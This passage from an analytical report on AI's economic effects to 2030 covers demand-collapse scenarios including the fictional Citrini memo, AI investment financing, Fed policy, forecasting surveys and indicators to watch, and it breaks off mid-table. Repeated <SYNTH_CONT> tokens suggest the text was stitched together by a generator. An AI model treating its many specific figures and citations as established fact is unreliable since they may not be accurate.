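| Left for investment, government and exports | 1.0 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 8.8 |

Consumer spending falls only in the last column, so the clearest risk of weak demand comes with moderate growth and severe disruption. The split is rough, because some capital income goes to pension funds and taxes, and retirees and governments spend more than 20 cents of each dollar they receive.

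Investment could easily fill the gap while companies are still building data centers. In the substantial case, the additional capital is worth almost half of annual GDP, so building it in three and a half years would take about 14 percent of GDP a year. After that, replacing worn-out capital would take only 2.4 percent of GDP a year. A shortage of demand is therefore more likely after the building boom than during it, and a scenario that stops in 2030 could end before the shortage appears.

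Too little saving can also shrink an economy. Imas summarizes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the next generation's capital. As software lasts longer, companies need fewer programmers, wages fall and people save less. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level as the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so this mechanism matters little for 2030.

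### The Citrini memo

The best-known account of a demand collapse is *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 that the investment research firm CitriniResearch published in February with the investor Alap Shah. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The firm calls the memo a scenario, not a prediction.

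In the story, AI works as well as its developers hope. Companies replace office staff with AI agents, profits rise, and the savings go into more AI. Displaced workers take lower-paid jobs and push down pay in those jobs. People who still have office jobs save more in case they lose them. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Companies with fewer customers then replace more staff to protect their profits.

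The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and the trouble spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Life insurers hold many of these loans, so household savings are at risk. By mid-2028, investors doubt that even well-paid borrowers with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. Those loans were sound when the banks made them, but the borrowers' incomes have since fallen.

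A forum discussion with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, quotes a report that the memo rattled investors as the Dow Jones index fell 822 points. Shares of DoorDash, a delivery company that the memo uses as an example, fell 6.6 percent.

Economists objected most to the memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. As Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out, every dollar of output is income to someone. The accounts also divide all output by who buys it:

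GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

If GDP rises, at least one component of spending must rise too. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the story works only if workers' income collapses and owners spend none of theirs, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Lower profits at one company also leave money with someone else. Barro notes in *Good Things Are Good* that if competition wiped out DoorDash's margins, customers, drivers and restaurants would share the savings.

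The accounting argument refutes Ghost GDP but not the memo's recession, in which GDP does fall from 2027. The identity holds in a depression as well as in a boom, because output falls to match spending. Critics also have to show that owners would spend or invest enough to prevent the recession.

In the memo, consumption is 70 percent of the economy, so a 3 percent fall in consumer spending would remove about $630 billion a year from a $30 trillion economy. The large cloud companies in the memo spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centers, but only an increase in that spending would offset the loss, and only the part of the increase that went to American producers.

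Albrecht also argues that spending would slow the spiral, because when AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for other things. Citadel adds that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, raising its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. When Citadel replied, job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. These are good reasons to doubt the memo's dates, since slower displacement would leave more time for new spending and new jobs. They are weaker evidence against a later shortage of demand.

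Lichtenberg also reports a historical comparison that some commentators think supports part of the memo. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the historian Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. It shows that workers can go decades without wage gains while the economy grows, but that growth makes it a poor precedent for a collapse in demand.

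### An investment boom that disappoints

AI spending supported US growth in 2025, though by less than many headlines suggested. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) subtract imported equipment. A server assembled in Mexico around a Taiwanese chip counts as American investment, but the United States didn't produce it, so it adds nothing to GDP.

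| Percentage points, annualized | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| From technology investment, net of imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| From consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If imports were not subtracted, the first-quarter contribution would have been more than 1 point instead of 0.3. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give closer to 15 percent. The data cover all information technology because the national accounts don't separate out AI. The data also leave out sales of AI services. Measured by what technology industries produced, the contribution was larger, at about 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second.

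Imports would also soften a bust. Technology investment is about 4 percent of GDP. If it fell by a quarter and half of the cut was in imports, the direct loss would be about 0.5 percent of GDP. That is a third of what AI adds by 2030 in the modest case, but too little to cause a deep recession by itself. A larger loss would have to come through falling share prices, defaults and cutbacks by companies in other industries.

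Whether the investment pays off depends on how long the equipment earns money. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, including the building and power supply. Cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack and spend about $0.2 million running it. At the lowest price, a fully rented rack pays for itself in about eight months:

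4.5 / (6.6 − 0.2) = 0.7 years

But if weaker demand halved both the rental price and the share of time rented, revenue would drop to $1.65 million a year, and the same rack would need about three years to recover its cost. Better chips might make it obsolete before then. Carpinelli and colleagues think this worry is partly overstated, because older chips can be moved to less demanding work. They are more concerned that companies must keep replacing equipment, which leaves less cash for investors even if sales grow quickly.

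Companies increasingly borrow to build AI infrastructure. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate from November that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That is over twice last year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This total adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, many of which don't appear on balance sheets. It is not an estimate of losses. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress could spread through the financial system.

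Amazon's stake in Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Anthropic runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud, so money that Amazon invests can return to it as revenue. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose both cloud revenue and part of the value of its investment.

Barr's stalled-AI case describes this kind of disappointment for investors. In the Citrini memo, the AI companies keep prospering, and the losses fall on those who lent to the businesses and workers that AI replaces. A scenario that includes a financial crisis therefore has to specify whether AI has succeeded or failed, because different lenders lose money in each case.

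### What the Federal Reserve could do

When companies lay people off because customers are spending less, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. Borrowing becomes cheaper, spending recovers and companies hire again. Fed governor Cook (2026) argues in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that this may not work when AI causes the unemployment. Growth could stay strong while displaced workers look for jobs, so the economy would have little spare capacity and rate cuts could raise inflation. Cook suggests that education and workforce policies may be better suited.

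In the extreme case, most of the unemployed are former office workers. Lower interest rates would increase demand for builders, who are already scarce. That would raise building costs without making it much easier for a former accountant to get a construction job.

In the Citrini memo, unemployment is almost as high but spending is falling and prices are under pressure, so rate cuts would be the right response. The forum discussion of the memo quotes the policy analyst Alex Armlovich, who argues that any lasting gap between output and consumption would be a failure of policy, because the Fed could quickly cut rates to zero and the government could then give consumers money. Another participant answers that the authorities might act too late or do too little, and that investors need to consider this risk even if it is small.

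Both arguments can be right, so a scenario with a demand shortfall should state what the Fed and Congress do. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether AI caused the long slump or the author assumed that neither would respond.

Cook also discusses the neutral interest rate, the rate that keeps employment as high as possible without adding to inflation. Heavy spending on data centers may have raised it. It could fall later if AI shifts income to well-off people, who save more. A lower neutral rate would leave the Fed less room to cut interest rates before they reach zero. Faster growth would raise the neutral rate, so an author who combines very fast growth with interest rates stuck at zero needs to explain why the extra saving has a stronger effect than the growth.

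### Adding shocks as branches

The simplest way to add these failures to a set of scenarios is to write them as branches. A branch follows an existing scenario up to some date, and then one failure occurs. The two paths have the same AI abilities when they split, so comparing them shows the effect of the failure.

*World 2030*, a simulation published by the blog Strange Loop Canon, divides the US economy into nine groups, including AI laboratories, employers, banks, workers and the Fed. It runs from late 2026 to the end of 2030 in six-month turns. All the groups move at once, then a referee checks their choices against constraints such as how long a power plant takes to build. The runs share one path until early 2028, then split into branches. In the Credit Crunch branch, private credit funds stop investors from withdrawing their money, and Congress bans bailouts. In Automated Assurance,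 insurers and courts accept mathematical proofs that software is safe, which makes it much cheaper for companies to adopt AI.

| In 2030 | Baseline | Automated Assurance | Credit Crunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Labor share (56.5% in 2026) | 55.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| Technology share prices (2026 = 100) | 78 | 109 | 85 |
| Entry-level office hiring (2026 = 100) | 61 | 58 | 64 |
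| Fed interest rate | 3.75% | 3.75% | 3.00% |

Entry-level hiring falls by about 40 percent in all three runs, so in this simulation the drop doesn't depend on either shock. Share prices end higher after the credit crunch than in the baseline, because bad loans clear quickly in 2028 and companies with cash buy the failed firms' assets cheaply. That result requires enough healthy buyers, and in a severe crisis investors would doubt there were enough.

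The simulation can't test the Citrini story, because its rules set GDP growth equal to productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. Under those rules, goods can never go unsold. If consumers stopped spending, GDP wouldn't fall unless the groups or the referee also reduced hours or productivity. The published results omit the unemployment rate and give GDP growth for 2030 but not the level of GDP. A deep recession in 2028 followed by a recovery could therefore look much like no recession in them.

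A better branch would track what the economy can produce separately from what people buy. Here is the substantial case with two invented shocks. In one, 4 percent of what the economy could produce in 2030 has no buyers. In the other, investors lose confidence and build only half the additional capital.

| Substantial case, start of 2030 | GDP relative to the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| No shock | +8.3% |
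| 4 percent of potential output unsold | +4.0% |
| Half the additional capital not built | +5.4% |
| Both | +1.2% |

Under Okun's law, a common rule of thumb, each 1 percent of missing demand adds about half a point to unemployment. A 4 percent shortfall would therefore raise the rate from 4.6 to about 6.6 percent, still within the range of recent US history.

The two shocks are easy to confuse because an investment bust usually causes both. Companies stop ordering equipment, which cuts demand immediately, and they have less computing power later, which limits what the economy can produce. A scenario that includes only the lost demand will overstate how fully GDP recovers once spending returns. Less computing power might also reduce the use of AI, an effect the table does not include.

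Adding each shock separately to three cases would bring the total to nine paths, too many for most readers. A demand shortfall is most worth adding to a case with severe disruption and moderate growth, where consumer spending is already weak. An investment bust fits the modest case best, because AI may earn too little there to repay what companies spent on it. AI also adds so little to GDP in that case that even a mild recession could leave the economy smaller in 2030 than it would have been without AI.

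## Attaching probabilities to the cases

Scenario writers can assign a probability to each case or to none. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, and neither do Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner for their four fiscal cases.

Korinek and colleagues want to make assumptions comparable, and a single probability would hide them. Two people could both give the extreme case a 5 percent chance, one because they doubt that AI will reach half of all tasks, the other because they accept that but doubt that firms will use AI on 60 percent of those tasks. Measured AI use has grown quickly with little visible effect on jobs, which fits the modest case but would also fit the early part of the extreme one, so the data can't yet be used to decide between them.

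Each case fixes reach, use, gain per task and several other inputs at exact values, and the chance that all of them turn out right is practically zero. Probabilities make sense only for a range of outcomes around each case, so someone has to decide where each range begins and ends.

The main argument for probabilities is that people need them to make decisions. An expensive program that helps only in the extreme case may be worth its cost if that case has a one in seven chance of happening, but not if the chance is one in a thousand. Probabilities also let people check later whose judgment was good.

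### The odds from economists and AI experts

The most detailed odds come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. It described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

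| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance programmer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

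An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the cases describe what AI can do, and that laws, customs or practical difficulties could delay its use. They solved the boundary problem by asking which case a panel of experts would pick in 2030 as the closest match to reality. These are the average odds, with the two groups of AI experts combined:

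| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Estimates vary more within each group than between the groups. For example, a quarter of the economists gave the slow case a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60 percent.

The sample may not represent economists well. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known ones, which included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but the weighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend a working day forecasting it.

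The odds also went out of date quickly. Another set of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey between February 9 and March 2, 2026. The median economist gave the rapid case 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and the slow case 25 percent instead of 40. AI experts gave the rapid case 23 percent instead of 15, and superforecasters 15 instead of 10. Some of the change may come from who answered, but AI was also improving. Once METR had measured a 12-hour time horizon early in 2026, the slow case's standard for programming no longer looked far off, even though freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks.

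Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on the milestone. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date is late partly because it depends on the hardest task. The rapid case requires AI to outperform people only at most tasks, so someone who expects full automation in the 2040s can still give the rapid case a fair chance by 2030.

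### What the economists expect from AI

Each respondent also forecast the economy based on their own view of how AI will develop, and then assuming that each case comes true. The table shows the median economist's answers. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date.

| | Latest figure | Own view, 2030 | Own view, 2050 | Rapid AI, 2030 | Rapid AI, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
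| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults in the labor force | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | 59% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

The forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with, most of which are close to 2 percent. The changes forecast under rapid AI are large but have precedents. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939, and labor-force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation by 2050, or about 10 million workers, to AI. The rest comes mostly from an aging population.

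The economists explained in writing why they expected such capable AI to add so little to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists slow adoption first, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to trade wars, falling immigration and an aging workforce, or to the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Several noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent.

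### Why the median hides a small chance of a boom

Growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case is 15 percent only in the final year, while Karger and colleagues asked about average growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030. Over that period, growth averages 7.9 percent a year in the extreme case, 3.7 percent in the substantial case and 2.3 percent in the modest case.

A probability-weighted average multiplies the growth in each case by its odds and adds up the results. With the economists' odds and their median forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI, it is

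0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent a year

This matches the growth they forecast directly. If rapid AI instead brought the extreme case's 7.9 percent, the average would be 3.1 percent. But the median, the value with half the probability on either side, would still be 2.6 percent, because it falls in the moderate case either way. Here are the two measures for different odds of such a boom, with the remaining probability split between slow and moderate AI in the same proportion as before:

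| Chance of 7.9 percent growth | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 14% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 2.6% |

Raising the probability from zero to 14 percent adds 0.8 percentage points a year to expected growth, or about 4 percent of GDP after five years, but does not change the median.

The published forecast of 2.5 percent is even less sensitive to small chances, because it is a median of medians. Each economist gave the growth rate they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, and Karger and colleagues then took the middle answer. They also asked for a rate that growth had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding, and the median answer was 4 percent. The typical economist therefore puts the chance of an 8 percent boom below 14 percent. A 5 percent chance of such a boom could leave all of these answers unchanged.

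When Karger and colleagues combined everyone's full range of forecasts, they capped growth at 10 percent so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the measured spread. The cap is sensible for measuring ordinary disagreement, but it removes some of the answers that matter most for calculating the mean.

### What the economists disagree about

Economists could disagree about future growth because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about how AI would develop. Karger and colleagues split the variance in forecasts, a measure of their spread, between the two sources and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about the effects of the same AI.

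They first fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high forecasts. They did this for the person's own view and for rapid AI, then worked out what the two implied for slow and moderate AI combined. Pooling all the economists gave a total variance, which they divided into four parts:

| Share of total variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Labor-force participation, 2050 |
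|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Where they do disagree about growth to 2030, their differing views on AI's effects explain about 50 times as much of the disagreement as their differing views on its abilities.

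This result is less independent of the growth forecasts than it looks. The last row of the table comes from a simple product:

disagreement about the level of AI = variance of the odds given to rapid AI × (extra growth under rapid AI)²

The pooled forecasts imply that rapid AI would add only about 1 point a year to growth, so disagreement about how likely it is hardly matters. If the economists expected 7.9 percent growth under rapid AI, the extra growth would be more than 5 points, and the same disagreement about odds would contribute about 30 times as much variance. That would be roughly half of what their disagreement about AI's effects contributes now. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore hold among people who expect a boom from advanced AI, even if it fails among these economists.

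Combining slow and moderate AI also moves some disagreement about AI into the second row, but probably only about 1 percent of the variance, because the economists' forecasts for those two cases are close. Two people may also imagine different AI when they read the same description, which is harder to measure. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

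### Three percent or fifteen

The rapid case describes more capable AI than the extreme case does. AI in the extreme case can affect 80 percent of cognitive work and no physical work, while rapid AI also includes robots that can work in any factory. Yet the economists expect much less from it. On most measures, their forecasts for rapid AI are close to the substantial case:

| By 2030 | Economists, rapid AI | Substantial case | Extreme case |
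|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 3.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| TFP growth, five-year average | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Change in the labor share | −3.5 points | −3.9 points | −14.8 points |
| Unemployment, compared with slow AI or no AI | +1.0 point | +0.8 points | +8.1 points |

Timing explains part of the gap. The economists' growth forecast ends at the start of 2030, but rapid AI need only exist by the end of that year, so much of its effect could come later. Their next forecast covers 2045 to 2049, so it would miss a boom in the 2030s. In the extreme case, most of the office work within AI's reach would be automated by the mid-2030s. Growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s therefore doesn't rule out an earlier boom, though there is little sign in the written explanations that the typical economist expects one.

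The larger difference is in how firms use AI. Korinek and colleagues fix use at 60 percent in the extreme case and have AI do nine tenths of its work alone. Karger and colleagues left both to the respondents. The median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 if progress is rapid. Their forecast of TFP growth is about 1 point a year above its recent rate, which adds up to 5 percent over five years. If AI only helped workers, Hulten's theorem would give

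0.6 × 0.24 × gain per task = 0.05

The gain per task would then be 0.35, close to the modest case's 0.30. The economists' answers are fairly consistent with one another if AI helps many people with their work and replaces few of them. The extreme case's other assumptions would produce the economists' GDP forecast only if use in 2030 were about 12 percent, barely above its estimated level today.

So little replacement is hard to reconcile with the description of rapid AI, in which AI outperforms all paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers at no greater cost. Yet the economists expect white-collar jobs in business and analysis to keep roughly their present share of the workforce, about 20 percent, in both 2030 and 2050. They expect the losses in skilled trades and industry, whose share would fall from about 13 percent to 8 percent by 2050. Korinek and colleagues place the losses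 in offices and expect a shortage of workers elsewhere, because they leave out robots.

One possible explanation, suggested by Karger and colleagues, is that respondents relied too heavily on past data, which the forecasting page displayed prominently. The form of the question can make a large difference. At the Threshold 2030 conference, held in Boston in October 2024, 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters described a world in which AI outperforms people at all cognitive work, and some included unemployment of 40 percent. When the same people forecast 2030 based on their own views of AI, they expected only slightly higher unemployment and a stable labor share. They may have thought such AI unlikely by 2030, but it is also easier to describe an upheaval than to enter one as a number next to a chart of the past 40 years.

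A minority of forecasters expect growth like that in the extreme case. In the rapid-AI scenario, a quarter of the AI experts in the main survey expected growth of at least 10 percent a year in the late 2040s. In the later panel, a quarter of the 51 computer scientists expected at least 9.3 percent a year by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts often expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. One economist thought growth could reach about 20 percent before resources, politics or people's capacity to consume held it back, but also saw a risk that people would lose control of AI and growth would fall to zero. A superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if AGI arrives, and entered −100 percent as the low forecast for 2050.

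The economists' skepticism is reasonable for 2030, given how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies and how much capital the extreme case needs. It is less convincing for 2050, because firms would have had 20 years to reorganize around AI that is better than people at most work.

The closest thing to a wrong answer here is to borrow odds from one set of cases for another. Suppose a reader gives the modest, substantial and extreme cases the economists' odds of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The average gain in GDP by 2030 would be

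0.39 × 1.6 + 0.47 × 8.3 + 0.14 × 32.4 = 9.1 percent

The economists' own growth forecast implies a gain of only about 2.5 percent over a path with 2 percent growth. They assign probabilities to what AI can do, while the cases of Korinek and colleagues also specify how much firms use it and how many workers it replaces.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues didn't ask the public for odds or growth rates. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about AI itself, and Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into inputs for the model:

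| Question about 2030 | Conversion | Median input |
|---|---|---|
| Which of eight tasks can AI do as well as a professional? | Reach = share of tasks × 0.95 × 0.62 | 0.44 |
| For what share of the tasks it can do will people use AI? | Use = middle of the chosen range | 0.40 |
| Who will do each of five tasks? | Automation share = average of 1 for AI alone, ½ for AI with a worker checking, 0 for a worker with AI's help | 0.47 |
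| How long does a suitable task take with AI? | Gain per task = log of the speedup | 0.44 |
| How many months will a displaced worker need to find a new occupation? | Search discount = 0.17 × 3 / months | 0.064 |

The eight tasks range from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In the first row, 0.62 is the share of workers in cognitive occupations, and 0.95 allows for office work that people will still do in person. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks, which gives 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.62, or 0.44.

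Views on the hardest tasks are split. Fifty-two percent expect AI to be able to run a small online business profitably without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, but 40 percent say it will never make one.

The estimate of reach depends heavily on the list of tasks. The survey also asked employed people how much of their working time they spend on tasks at which AI will match them by 2030. The median answer from cognitive workers was 27 percent, compared with the 71 percent implied by the task list. Using their answer would put reach at 0.27 × 0.62, or 0.17, which is below the modest case. With the other median inputs unchanged, the GDP gain would be about 4 percent, and the public's expectations would no longer look close to the substantial case.

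Korinek and colleagues could calculate complete results for only 3,259 people. Roughly half of the respondents, chosen at random, got questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and many others answered "not sure" to at least one question. People who gave a definite answer to every question may be more confident about AI than the rest, or more familiar with it.

This also explains why medians from the same survey can differ slightly. The median inputs in the table use everyone who answered a given question, while the median results use only the 3,259. Most questions offered ranges, so the medians also depend on how they are calculated. On the time needed with AI, the middle respondent is almost exactly on the border between "a little less time" and "about half the time". A plain median would jump from a gain of 0.22 to one of 0.69 if a few people changed their answers. Korinek and colleagues treat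 respondents as spread evenly within each range, which gives 0.44.

Running the median inputs through the model gives a different result from taking the median of everyone's results. For a hypothetical person who gives the median answer to every question, the model's approximate formula puts GDP roughly 10 percent above the no-AI path. When Korinek and colleagues run the model separately for each of the 3,259 people, the median gain is 8.6 percent. Few people are in the middle on every question, and the model multiplies their answers together.

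The middle half of these results runs from a gain of 3 percent to one of 19 percent. Each person gave a single best guess, so the range measures how much people differ, not how unsure any of them is. It therefore doesn't mean there is a 25 percent chance of a gain above 19 percent.

The public sounds much less optimistic when asked about the economy directly. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median member of the public expected growth to average 2.4 percent a year to 2030, while the median gain in the model implies growth of about 3.7 percent. The samples and dates differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. Either most people haven't worked out what their expectations of AI would mean for growth, or they expect the economy to respond less strongly than the model assumes.

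## Checking the scenarios against incoming data

Official statistics can't yet show which case the economy is following, because the three cases of Korinek and colleagues start from the same reach and use in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Some indicators should move earlier than others, though, and the model's formulas give rough values to expect for each case.

### How far apart the cases are in 2028

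Because the odds for reach and use grow at a constant rate along the model's S-shaped curves, their mid-2026 and 2030 values determine every date in between:

odds = odds in mid-2026 × (odds in 2030 / odds in mid-2026)^(years since mid-2026 / 3.5)

value = ceiling × odds / (1 + odds)

The start of 2028 is a year and a half after mid-2026. By then the odds for reach in the substantial case have grown from 0.289 to 0.476, which puts reach at 0.624 × 0.476 / 1.476, or 20.1 percent. The odds for use have grown from 0.111 to 0.239, which puts use at 19.3 percent. AI therefore does 0.201 × 0.193, or 3.9 percent, of all work. The same calculation for other dates gives:

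| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2028, the modest and extreme cases are about 5 points apart, a fifth of the gap two years later. If AI did 4 percent of all work in early 2028, the economy would be on the substantial path, but the same figure in early 2030 would put it on the modest one.

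Nobody can measure AI's share of work that precisely. The starting figure of 1.4 percent could be too low by a factor of two, a larger gap than the one between the modest and substantial cases in 2028. The growth of the share is more informative if researchers measure it the same way each time. Between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, the share should grow by a factor of 1.6 in the modest case, 2.8 in the substantial case and 5.3 in the extreme case.

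### What should move first

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, adoption and productivity gains grow. These are all inputs to the model. Their effects on national statistics come later and are harder to see.

AI can affect jobs only after companies use it on a task and save something by doing so. They can then leave positions empty when people quit, so job openings for office workers should fall and more of these workers should move to other occupations. Pay in the two groups of occupations should diverge only after that, because employers adjust pay slowly. Productivity rises when the time saved turns into output, and the labor share falls as spending moves from payroll to computing. Unemployment should be among the last measures to respond, because normal turnover absorbs the first job losses.

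Here are the readings to expect at the start of 2028, calculated from the model's formulas:

| Indicator | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI on tasks within its reach (10% in mid-2026) | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Fall in the cost of a task done with AI | 26% | 32% | 45% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.2% | −1.0% | −3.7% |
| Growth in output per worker during 2027 (1.7% without AI) | 1.9% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
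| GDP growth during 2027 (2.0% without AI) | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Labor share, change since mid-2026 | −0.1 points | −0.8 points | −3.1 points |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | at most 3.9% | at most 4.4% | at most 6.1% |

The growth figures are calculated as if displaced workers find new jobs at once, so they are somewhat too high, perhaps by a percentage point in the extreme case. The unemployment figures are calculated as if none do.

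The table leaves out pay by occupation because those figures depend on the model's full labor market. By 2030, pay in non-cognitive occupations rises relative to pay in cognitive occupations by less than 1 percent in the modest case, 6 percent in the substantial case and about 50 percent in the extreme case.

If GDP grew 2 or 3 percent in 2027, the extreme case as Korinek and colleagues specify it would be almost impossible to defend. A breakthrough in 2028 could still push AI off its S-shaped curve and cause a later takeoff. The modest and substantial cases take longer to tell apart. Their growth rates differ by about 1 percentage point in 2027 and by 1.7 points in 2028, when growth in the substantial case reaches about 4 percent.

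### Where the economy stands

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate shows how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, which rarely happens. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2 percent in each of the next two quarters. Growth over the four quarters averaged about 2.2 percent. For the fourth quarter of 2026, Chinn (2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9 percent in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

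Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the past year it rose 2.4 percent, barely faster than the trend of 2.3 percent a year that began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth averaged 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has averaged 2.2 percent since 1947.

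Other explanations fit that timing better than AI does. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Barr traces the improvement to the pandemic. Workers were scarce afterward, so companies invested in labor-saving equipment, and a wave of new businesses increased competition.

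The labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below half.

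Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell, to 4.0 percent, because 178,000 people left the labor force.

Read one at a time, these figures support almost any case:

| Latest reading | What it resembles |
|---|---|
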